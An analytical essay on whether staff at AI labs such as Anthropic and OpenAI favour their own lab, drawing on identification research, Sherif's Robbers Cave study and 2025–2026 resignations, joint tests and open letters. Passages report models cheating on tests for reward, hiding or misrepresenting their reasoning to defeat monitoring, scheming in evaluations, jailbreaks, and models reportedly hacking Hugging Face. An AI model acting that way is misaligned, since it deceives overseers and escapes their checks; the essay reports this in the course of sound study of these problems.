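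Worrying more about AI doesn't protect a researcher from this mistake and may make it worse, because the more dangerous the technology seems, the more it seems to matter that the right company leads. A researcher who believes their lab would halve the risk sees a gap of 2 percentage points if the risk under a rival is 4 percent, and a gap of 20 points if it is 40 percent. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe in the double digits and still joined Anthropic, though he was more critical of his new employer than the researcher in this example.

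Labs may also benefit from different estimates of the overall risk. Anthropic would have less reason to exist if AI were harmless, so its staff have a motive to take the danger seriously, while a company that releases its models openly has a motive to play it down. Field mentions Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. His opinion alone can't show that Meta influenced it. Still, if companies do bias their staff in opposite directions, an average for all lab staff could hide it.

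The idea that the bias lies in how employees compare their lab with rivals is still a hypothesis. It fits what Zarkesh and Coxon reported about Anthropic, where people took the risk seriously and trusted no rival to handle it. It fits OpenAI less well if leogao is right that most employees there don't consider extinction a serious possibility. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, one lab researcher was impressed by how openly the company's leaders discussed the dangers of automating AI research. That is a favorable view of the leaders, but it isn't a comparison with rival leaders.

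### What would show that joining a lab changes estimates

The before-and-after surveys described earlier could build on an existing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers whose views the institute tracks every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that because the panel is consistent, researchers can follow how individual members change their minds. Researchers could record when a member takes a job at a lab and compare that person with similar members who turned down an offer.

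Each member would need to estimate the chance of disaster overall and the chance if each lab were in the lead. If joining a lab affects people as the toxicology surveys might suggest, new employees' estimates should fall for every lab. If it produces favoritism, their estimate for their own lab should fall relative to the others, whatever happens to the overall figure. If neither shift is larger than among people who turned down offers, hiring better explains any difference between lab staff and academics.

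A study would need many participants to detect a modest effect. Suppose that joining a lab lowers a person's risk estimate for that lab by 4 percentage points, and that estimates also change for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The study would then need about 100 people who joined and 100 who did not to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary expert panel is unlikely to have 100 members move to frontier labs within a few years.

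The name-swapping experiment would give quicker results, though it can't show whether the job caused the effect. It would be more informative if some staff saw no lab name. In *The Interplay of Science, Values, and Experiences Among Scientists* (1992), interviewers read 1,461 scientists a description of the evidence on dioxin, radon or tobacco smoke, but told only half of them which substance it was. Suppose lab staff put a safety plan's chance of failure at 20 percent when no lab is named, 18 percent when the plan is labeled as their own lab's and 30 percent when it is labeled as the rival's. Most of the 12-point gap between the two labs would then come from distrust of the rival rather than faith in their own lab.

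## What insiders who criticize their own lab show

Some safety researchers who expect AI to be dangerous say publicly that their own company is unprepared for it. Belonging to a lab may do little to suppress their judgment. But they may also distrust the whole industry and still consider their own lab the least bad, in which case their criticism is weak evidence about favoritism.

### Four forms of attachment

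An employee can be both proud of a company and embarrassed by it. Kreiner and Ashforth (2004), in *Evidence toward an expanded model of organizational identification*, surveyed 330 employed adults to test whether such mixed feelings differ from identifying less with the company. They measured identification and three alternatives to it, using six statements for each. Mullins, End and Carlin (2010), in *Validating Kreiner and Ashforth's Organizational Identification Measure in an Engineering Context*, give a typical statement from each set.

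| Form | Meaning | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Feeling at one with the organization | "This organization's successes are my successes." |
| Disidentification | Defining oneself by not being what the organization is | "I am embarrassed to be part of this organization." |
| Ambivalent identification | Identifying with some aspects of the organization while rejecting others | "I have contradictory feelings about this organization." |
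| Neutral identification | Taking little interest in the organization | "I give little thought to the concerns of this organization." |

Kreiner and Ashforth concluded that the four forms are distinct, using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well people's answers fit a proposed set of underlying attitudes. People tended to be more ambivalent when their job made conflicting demands, when their organization's identity seemed inconsistent, or when they felt their employer had broken an unwritten promise. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of its commitment to pause might have felt that the company broke such a promise when it dropped the commitment.

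Mullins and colleagues found the forms harder to separate among about 70 employees of an American engineering company, where scores for ambivalence and disidentification correlated at 0.83. Few of these employees felt much of either, though, so a difference would have been hard to detect. After the company proposed changing its pension plan, disidentification rose slightly at one of its two sites, while identification did not change significantly. Only about 20 people at that site answered both surveys, but the result suggests that employees can become more embarrassed by a company without feeling less attached to it.

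People can also have mixed feelings about their profession. *Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* found the same four forms in how 251 Indian call center employees felt about their occupation. A safety researcher could therefore identify fully with AI safety but feel ambivalent about the lab.

### Defining oneself against an organization

Kimberly Elsbach and C. B. Bhattacharya studied disidentification through attitudes to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun rights group. *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not* (2001) describes disidentification as having two parts. People see their own identity as separate from the organization's, and they see themselves as in a hostile relationship with it, for example as its rivals or enemies. In INFORMS's *Negative Perception of NRA, Controversial Organizations Helps Many Maintain a Positive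 Identity* (2001), Elsbach gives the example of a person who feels no connection with any gun control group but a clear separation from the NRA.

In *Us Versus Them*, Bhattacharya and Elsbach (2002) then mailed a survey to 1,000 households in a large city in the southeastern United States. They analyzed replies from 405 people who knew something about the NRA. Of these, 55 identified with it, 57 disidentified and 293 did neither. The disidentification statements reversed those in Mael's questionnaire. For example, respondents rated how far they agreed that the NRA's failures were their successes and that criticism of it felt like a personal compliment.

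People who disidentified with the NRA talked about it in public as much as people who identified with it. But identifiers were more likely than neutral people to volunteer, donate or join an organization because of their views, and disidentifiers were not. Compared with identifiers, disidentifiers also said their opinion of the NRA came more from their values and less from personal experience.

An Anthropic employee could identify with Anthropic and disidentify with OpenAI, and so enjoy OpenAI's embarrassments as small victories. This would raise the employee's rating of Anthropic and lower their rating of OpenAI. However, some of the people at Anthropic who distrust OpenAI used to work there, so their distrust may owe more to experience than the distrust of the NRA's opponents did. Rejecting OpenAI also doesn't require admiring Anthropic, since someone who leaves OpenAI in anger may join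 Anthropic without much affection for it.

### Why loyal members may dissent most

Dominic Packer's normative conflict model predicts that people who criticize a group are often strongly attached to it. Strongly identified members usually follow the group's norms more closely than others do, but if they come to believe that a norm is harming the group, they become the most willing to challenge it. Weakly identified members have less reason to challenge it and can drift away instead.

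In *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, Packer (2010) tested this on 145 students at the University of Toronto. He told them that 84 percent of their fellow students held an unwelcome opinion, either a fairly positive attitude to plagiarism or support for limits on free speech on campus. A random half then wrote about how this opinion could harm the group, while the others wrote about how it could harm individual members. All the students then rated from 1 to 6 how willing they were to oppose the opinion publicly, for example by giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

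Among students who had thought about harm to the group, each extra point of identification on a six-point scale went with 0.31 more points of willingness to dissent. Identification made no significant difference among those who had thought about harm to individuals. The students only said what they would be willing to do, and opposing plagiarism is unlikely to harm a student much.

Studies in more demanding settings had similar results. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) examined constructive deviance, which means breaking an organization's rules to help it. Working adults who identified more with their employer broke rules in this way more often only if the conflict between its norms and a better standard made them very uncomfortable. Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, surveyed 455 South Korean military cadets and their supervisors. Cadets who identified more with the institution spoke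 up more, but speaking up was associated with better performance ratings only among those who identified strongly. A lab could similarly tolerate criticism from its most devoted staff and resent the same criticism from others.

If Packer is right, whether researchers publicly criticize their lab is poor evidence of how loyal they are. His experiment also suggests that loyal members limit their objections to norms that harm the group. A low opinion of rival labs does not obviously harm a lab, and may even help it by making the staff work harder. Loyal members may therefore criticize their lab's safety plans but not its view of its rivals. Nobody has tested this at an AI company.

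### Coxon's resignation

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then on Anthropic's pretraining team. According to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026), his posts drew millions of views, and he left mainly because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement. He expected self-improving systems to become superhuman hackers and to acquire real power and resources. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence.

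*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both labs he had worked for of acting irresponsibly. This is good evidence that working at Anthropic doesn't force a person to think well of it. Because he condemned both labs, loyalty to either one can't easily explain his verdict. But he gave it as he left, and his colleagues at Anthropic had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fears. If he described them accurately, they saw the danger clearly and still ranked their own lab first.

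Nolan notes that, until then, researchers who resigned with public warnings had mostly criticized OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about, felt more attached to the company, or left less often.

### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

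Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them toward better behavior. In his view, companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

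Agreeing about the danger took less independence than it might seem. Concern about extinction is part of Anthropic's identity, and Amodei himself called for a slower pace five days after Coxon's posts. At Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone is closer to following a norm than to breaking one. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is different because it concerns a serious failing of his own company in his own field. He made it while the company was preparing to sell shares, so he was evidently willing to say something that could embarrass his employer.

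Neither man repeated Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and neither said another lab would be a better leader. Marks's phrase about less responsible competitors fits the idea that staff criticize the industry while ranking their own lab first, but only if he shares the fear he describes, which he attributed to AI companies in general. The fear could also be correct at most of them, since every lab except the least responsible has a less responsible competitor.

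Marks's remark about seniority also has at least two possible explanations. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, which would suggest that years of membership do not impair judgment. But many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and have had the most time to be promoted, so they may have been the most worried people in the company from the start.

Even harsh criticism of one's own lab can leave favoritism unchanged, as the earlier model of ratings shows. Suppose a researcher at lab A rates its safety 8 out of 10 and lab B's 5, while impartial raters put A one point ahead. After a series of alarming incidents, the researcher lowers the scores to 4 and 1, and the impartial raters also lower both of theirs by four points. The researcher now sounds like a severe critic of A but still puts it three points ahead of B, two more than the impartial raters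 do.

### Doubts that stayed private

People who keep their doubts to themselves leave no public record of them unless they write about them later, as Vendrov did in his memoir of Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023. By November 2022 he had lost his motivation. He had expected to help decide how the company would put its models to good use, but found that others had already made most of those decisions and that the plan was to automate customer support and similar work to raise money for research. Anthropic's alignment research also failed to convince him, because he couldn't see how training helpful and honest assistants would work for far more capable systems.

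He suppressed these doubts partly because he admired his colleagues, but also because the leaders responded well to criticism and he knew from earlier research that he was too fond of his own grand theories. In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He agreed, but concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments. When he told his manager that he wasn't working on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours to make time for them.

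Vendrov deferred to people he admired, and fear of punishment plays little part in his account. A company can discourage doubt in this way even when it has open discussions, because an employee who loses an argument to an admired colleague assumes, sometimes correctly, that the colleague is right. His experience suggests that identification affects judgment, although admiration for clever colleagues could have had the same effect on someone who felt no attachment to the company.

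The doubts he describes were mostly about whether Anthropic's work was worthwhile, and they seldom involved comparing it with OpenAI. When they did, he was even-handed. One night he lay awake over a post about why both companies had given their assistants the same "traumatized bureaucrat" personality. He decided that this personality was the most useful one to powerful customers, and blamed both companies for it.

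Vendrov asks readers not to treat the memoir as a description of what Anthropic is like. He held a junior role for a short time, wrote down very little, and gives the gist of conversations from memory, with some details changed to protect people's identities. He also chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he could share them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Readers therefore learn that he lost arguments about alignment but not what the arguments were, so they can't judge whether he was right to give in.

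In his companion essay, Vendrov sums up Anthropic's shared story as "we are the good guys". He compares it to defending the American invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein's regime was worse. A group that judges itself this way can admit to a lot of wrongdoing, as long as it keeps what he calls a "healthy margin of moral superiority" over its rivals. If he is right, people at Anthropic can criticize the company frankly and still strongly favor it.

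### Models that staff don't want to release

The anonymous employees and other insiders in Axios's November 2026 report went further than Hubinger and Marks. Mills writes that researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then fail.

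The sources gave two technical reasons for their fear. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so it also teaches capable models to cheat when cheating raises the score. The most advanced models also increasingly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it, which undermines monitoring that relies on reading it.

Several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These views are hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Senior researchers and executives may differ in how concerned they are. Or executives may worry sincerely about superintelligence in general but be too relaxed about the model they are about to sell.

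Mills does not say how many sources worked at OpenAI and how many at Anthropic, or what each lab's sources thought of the other lab. The sources' distrust of their own executives therefore doesn't show how they ranked the two labs.

Some staff favored never releasing future frontier models outside the companies. This position combines alarm about the technology with considerable trust in one's employer, because the company could still use the model to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Staff who would accept internal use by their own lab but not by a competitor would show the pattern Coxon described.

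### Critics at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has had more public critics than Anthropic, and some of them ranked it below a rival. Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling superhuman AI with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He also told OpenAI's remaining staff that he was counting on them to change its culture, as Packer would expect of a strongly identified member. Less than two weeks later he joined Anthropic. His years at OpenAI had not stopped him from preferring another lab, though after the move he had a new employer to be loyal to.

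Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left that October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Like Hubinger, he criticized his own lab by an absolute standard and didn't rank it against the others, so a person could agree with him and still want OpenAI to lead.

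Clearer examples come from Google, where some people worried about AI or criticized the company while still thinking well of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He also said Google had "acted very responsibly". He may have been right, and he no longer had to say it, but he was warning much more about the technology than about Google.

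In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. They argued that this work damaged "our position as leaders in ethical and responsible AI" and broke the company's own principles. The letter concerned military use rather than loss of control over AI, but it fits Packer's model well, because the signatories objected to a policy as harmful to the group and appealed to what they thought the group stood for. They also took for granted that Google DeepMind was more responsible than its competitors.

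Google DeepMind's safety researchers have produced nothing as blunt as Hubinger's posts, apart from the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, which staff at several labs signed. The reason may be that they are content, or that a large company has stricter rules about what its staff say in public.

Leike and Coxon both judged their own lab harshly enough to leave it. None of the current employees named here said that a particular rival would handle powerful AI better than their own company. Such a statement would be much stronger evidence against favoritism than another warning about extinction. It would also be the hardest for an employee to make in public, because colleagues could forgive a warning about the technology more easily than an endorsement of a competitor.

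## Whether a shared identity and joint work reduce the bias

Staff might judge rival labs more fairly if they saw themselves and their rivals as members of one larger group, such as people trying to build AI safely. Psychologists call this a superordinate identity. Some experiments suggest that it reduces favoritism and that working toward a shared goal helps create it. The labs also provide some evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and employees of competing labs signed joint letters in 2026.

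### Rattlers and Eagles

In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged 11 and 12 to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They chose well-adjusted boys who had never met and who came from similar, stable families, so that neither differences in background nor old quarrels could explain how groups of them got on (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*).

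The boys first lived in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, which developed their own leaders and customs. The researchers then brought the groups together for a tournament that only one could win. The boys soon traded insults and raided each other's cabins.

Finally, the researchers tried to make peace through shared meals, a film and fireworks, but the boys used these events to exchange more insults. The researchers then set problems that neither group could solve alone: a failed water supply, a film that cost more than either group could afford, and a truck that wouldn't start when it was supposed to fetch food. Hostility returned after the first joint tasks but faded as the tasks continued. The share of friendship choices that went to the other group rose from 6.4 to 36.4 percent among the Rattlers and from 7.5 to 23.2 percent among the Eagles.

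These figures show that the boys came to like each other more. During the conflict, the researchers had also asked them to judge both sides' performances, and the boys overestimated their own side's and underestimated the other's. That test is closer to what lab staff do when they compare companies. The researchers did not repeat it after the joint tasks because they feared disrupting the camp, so the study can't show whether cooperation made the boys' judgments more accurate.

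In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) describes how much the staff interfered. At an earlier camp in 1953, they pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Sherif later dismissed that study as a failure. For Robbers Cave, his colleague O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he thought they would be more competitive, and the staff let the Eagles win the tournament for fear they would go home if they lost. Perry also cites Michael Billig's point that the experimenters were a third group at the camps.

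Most of this weakens Sherif's account of how the conflict started. His account of how it ended is weak because it rests on a single camp with no comparison group. The boys might have calmed down anyway once the tournament was over, whereas AI labs are still competing.

### One group instead of two

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed the common in-group identity model to explain results like Sherif's. They argued that cooperation leads people to see two groups as one, and that people then favor former outsiders as they already favor members. According to Dovidio, Gaertner and Shnabel, reminding people of something the groups already share, such as a school or a nation, can have the same effect.

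*Reducing Intergroup Bias* (Gaertner, Mann and colleagues, 1989) reports an experiment in which 360 undergraduates worked in teams of three before the experimenters brought pairs of teams together. The experimenters encouraged some participants to think of themselves as one group of six, others as six separate individuals, and the rest as two teams. Both the one-group and the separate-individuals conditions reduced bias compared with the two-team condition. Participants who saw one group came to like their former opponents more, while those who saw separate individuals came to like their former teammates less.

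This difference would matter at an AI lab. Suppose an outside panel scores lab A's safety 6 out of 10 and lab B's 5, while A's staff give their own lab 8 and B 5. By the earlier measure, A's staff favor their lab by two points. If they begin to see B's staff as part of their own group, they may raise B's score to 7. Their favoritism then disappears because they judge the gap between the labs correctly, but they overrate both labs by two points. If they instead lower their own lab's score to 6, they will be right about both.

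The students had belonged to their teams only briefly and were not paid in equity, so loyalty to an employer is probably harder to weaken.

### What contact can do

In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of contact between groups. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of about −0.21. Contact accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. The link was stronger when the groups had equal status, common goals and support from authorities, but contact usually helped even without these conditions.

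Sherif found that contact alone didn't reduce the bias between groups of boys at his camp, but the boys had just spent days competing against each other. Similarly, staff from different labs usually meet while their companies are competing. Many lab researchers already have friends at a rival lab.

In a later analysis, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) found that contact reduced prejudice more by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy than by adding to people's knowledge of the other group. A dinner for safety researchers from two labs might therefore make them friendlier without teaching either side much about how the other decides when to release a model.

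### Whose idea of a responsible developer

A shared identity can also make favoritism worse. In *Social Discrimination and Tolerance in Intergroup Relations* (1999), Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued that people judge another group by the standards of a wider group that includes both. Members of each group tend to assume that their own qualities are typical of the wider group, which Mummendey and Wenzel call in-group projection. The other group's differences then look like failings. Sven Waldzus and his colleagues found examples of this in *Of Bikers, Teachers and Germans* (2004), where subgroups disagreed about which of them best represented the wider group.

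Two labs' staff could both value responsible development and still think less of each other because of it. Suppose lab A scores 9 out of 10 for holding back risky models and 5 for giving people wide access to AI, while lab B scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, both labs average 7. If A's staff give caution three-quarters of the weight, they will put their own lab at 8 and B at 6:

A = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8

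B = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 = 6

If B's staff give access three-quarters of the weight, they will score B at 8 and A at 6. The two groups agree on all the facts, but each rates its own lab two points higher on responsibility.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in roughly this way in July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI was among the 235 companies that eventually signed it. Anthropic did not sign, and published a statement warning that such models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, though it said it had never advocated a ban. Staff at either company could see their employer's position as the responsible one.

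Seeing the shared group as diverse may reduce the bias. Waldzus and his colleagues (2003) found that Germans who thought of Europe as diverse were less likely to treat Germany as the model European country, and had a better opinion of Poles. Lab staff could similarly accept that there are several ways to be a responsible developer. But this tolerance needs limits, because a lab that skips its safety tests isn't being responsible.

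Stressing only a shared identity can also increase bias. In *Subgroup Relations* (2000), Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg found that science and humanities students showed more bias when the researchers stressed only their shared university than when they stressed both the university and the students' own field. People who fear that their group will lose its identity within a larger one may try harder to set it apart. A joint project should therefore let participants keep identifying with Anthropic or OpenAI. However, Wenzel and his colleagues (2003) found that in-group projection was associated with identifying strongly with both the subgroup and the wider group, so encouraging both identities could increase projection.

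### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some external safeguards so the tests could run. They published their reports that August.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best of the models at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. On questions that tested whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests.

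Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Each lab therefore published results in which its rival did better, which a strongly biased lab would have been reluctant to do. But they had agreed to publish, and each knew that the other could check its work. OpenAI's researchers noted that the prompts for one of the tests on which Claude did well came from attacks on OpenAI's models, so Claude may have had an advantage. This caveat is fair, but it also makes a rival's success look less impressive. It is unclear whether they looked as hard for such caveats when their own models did better.

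The exercise didn't meet Sherif's definition of a shared goal, because each lab could have tested its own models without the other. Friction between the labs also continued. AINews reports that Anthropic later cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing the team of breaking the terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve rival products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the cutoff was unrelated to the exercise. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped the cooperation would continue.

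### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to put aside their differences and refuse the same demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that the organizers did not work for any AI company but verified that every signatory was a current employee of Google or OpenAI. About half signed anonymously. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) reported more than 200 signatures, and Fortune (2026) later reported nearly 900. Most of the early signatures came from Google.

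The signatories had noticed a coordination problem. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that the government was dividing the companies with "fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy works only if nobody knows where the others stand. Suppose an OpenAI employee would support a refusal only if Google refused too, and a Google employee would support one only if OpenAI did. Both would give in if each expected the other to, even though both would rather refuse. Favoritism makes this outcome more likely, because an employee who believes that the rival lab has no principles will expect it to give in.

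The letter did not prevent OpenAI from making its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic, but OpenAI announced the agreement at almost the same time. OpenAI lost at least one employee over the controversy, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on hardware and robotics. Google later made a Pentagon deal too. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a protest letter at Google had about a thousand signatures, but also that Google had made organizing harder by closing many internal mailing lists after an earlier dispute over military work.

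The signatories publicly preferred a competitor's policy to the one they feared their own leaders would accept, which is some evidence against favoritism. But the letter concerned a single policy, and people can think Anthropic was right about surveillance without trusting it to build superintelligence.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement came on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Employees of competing labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites experts who said that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals might overtake it. This shared goal is much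 closer than the mutual tests to the kind that reconciled Sherif's boys.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

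| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn counts depend on what people write in their profiles and may include contractors or former employees. The Google figure is the least reliable. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so 10,219 can cover only part of the company, and the signatories listed under Google include a security officer at Google Cloud who may not belong to that part.

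Even if we knew exactly what percentage of each lab's staff signed, we could infer little about safety researchers. Suppose that 40 percent of safety researchers and 1 percent of other staff sign at every lab. If safety researchers make up 20 percent of lab A's staff and 5 percent of lab B's, about 8.8 percent of A's staff and 3 percent of B's will sign, even though safety researchers sign at the same rate at both labs. Anthropic's staff also knew that their chief executive had signed and that the company supported the statement. OpenAI endorsed the statement too.

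A signature also doesn't show what someone thinks of rival labs. An employee might sign because they trust other labs to keep an agreement, or because they distrust those labs and think they need outside control. Either motive could explain Anthropic's high signing rate. Amodei signed, and so did Carlsmith and Coxon, who were far more critical of the industry.

The wording made it easy for people with different views to agree. Nate Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of a test environment or AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it won more support. But the ambiguity also lets each lab's staff imagine a slowdown designed around their own practices. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic did propose different limits.

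Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he was glad that the need for this option was "consensus across labs". Showing this agreement may be the statement's most useful effect on favoritism. An Anthropic employee who assumed that nobody at OpenAI cared about the danger could now see that hundreds of people there had signed, including its chief scientist.

### When rivals agree too much

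Cooperation between labs can harm people outside them. Competition law generally forbids companies to agree to produce less, and a joint slowdown might look like such an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July statement but warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Asking a government to act is legally safer than making a private deal, but it can still help the companies that ask. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026), critics including David Sacks warn that greater scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies. Amodei replies that a developer can't withdraw or repair an open-weight model after releasing it. He may be right, but Anthropic would benefit from the restrictions either way.

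If the staff of two labs came to trust each other completely, they might also accept each other's weak safety tests. Publishing both sets of results from the mutual evaluation guarded against this by letting outsiders question them.

A shared identity could also turn staff against critics who don't build AI. Sherif found in his first camp, in 1949, that a common enemy could unite two groups. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, he explains that he did not use this method at Robbers Cave because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. The labs have many potential common enemies, including Chinese developers, campaigners and supporters of open models.

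The effect depends largely on which identity the staff share. People who think of themselves as AI builders may dismiss the Center for AI Safety as outsiders who don't understand the work. People who think of themselves as part of the AI safety community would count the Center's researchers as members, but might feel they have less in common with their own lab's sales team. The second identity seems more likely to keep safety researchers open to criticism, though it could lead them to ignore people who consider biased AI systems or lost jobs more urgent than extinction.

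### Assessors inside the labs

Outside assessors can provide a less biased judgment without changing how staff feel about rival labs. With the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman have promised, these assessors could see unpublished precautions and failures that the Future of Life Institute's panel cannot. An organization that worked inside several labs could also compare them by the same standard.

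Assessors who spend a year with a lab's staff and admire their work may start to identify with the lab. American bank regulators, who station examiners inside large banks, rotate them partly for this reason. A lab can also influence assessors by deciding what to show them, what they may publish and whether to renew the arrangement. Even full access may not be enough if employees are afraid to talk, as some at OpenAI may be since the firings there.

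An assessor's report that OpenAI's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's should narrow the gap that Anthropic's staff see between the companies, but only if they believe it. If they accepted the assessor's praise of their own lab but rejected equally well-supported praise of OpenAI, a lack of access to information would not explain their bias.

### Measuring a change of view

Labs could test whether joint work reduces favoritism by choosing participants at random. Suppose 200 safety researchers volunteer for 100 places on a three-month project with a rival lab. The labs could fill the places by lottery and ask all 200 volunteers to rate both labs before and after the project. If participants' average rating of the rival rose from 5 to 6.5 and the other volunteers' rose from 5 to 5.5, the project would account for about one point of the participants' increase. Comparing people who signed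 a letter with people who didn't would be much less informative, because the signers may already have thought better of rivals.

The ratings should cover several things that cooperation could change separately:

- how much participants like the rival's staff;
- how far they trust its leaders;
- how well they think it handles specific dangers;
- how they rate their own lab and outside critics.

If only the first rating improved, the project would have produced friendships without changing the comparison used to justify racing. If both labs' ratings rose well above an independent panel's, participants might have become biased toward the whole industry.

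To test for in-group projection, researchers could ask staff at both labs to divide 100 points among practices that make a developer responsible, such as delaying dangerous models, publishing test results and giving outsiders access. They could then check whether staff gave the most points to whatever their own lab did best, and whether the two labs' answers moved closer together after the project. Because the boys in Sherif's study went back to fighting after their first joint tasks, researchers should ask again several months later, preferably just after one lab has released a model that beats the other's.
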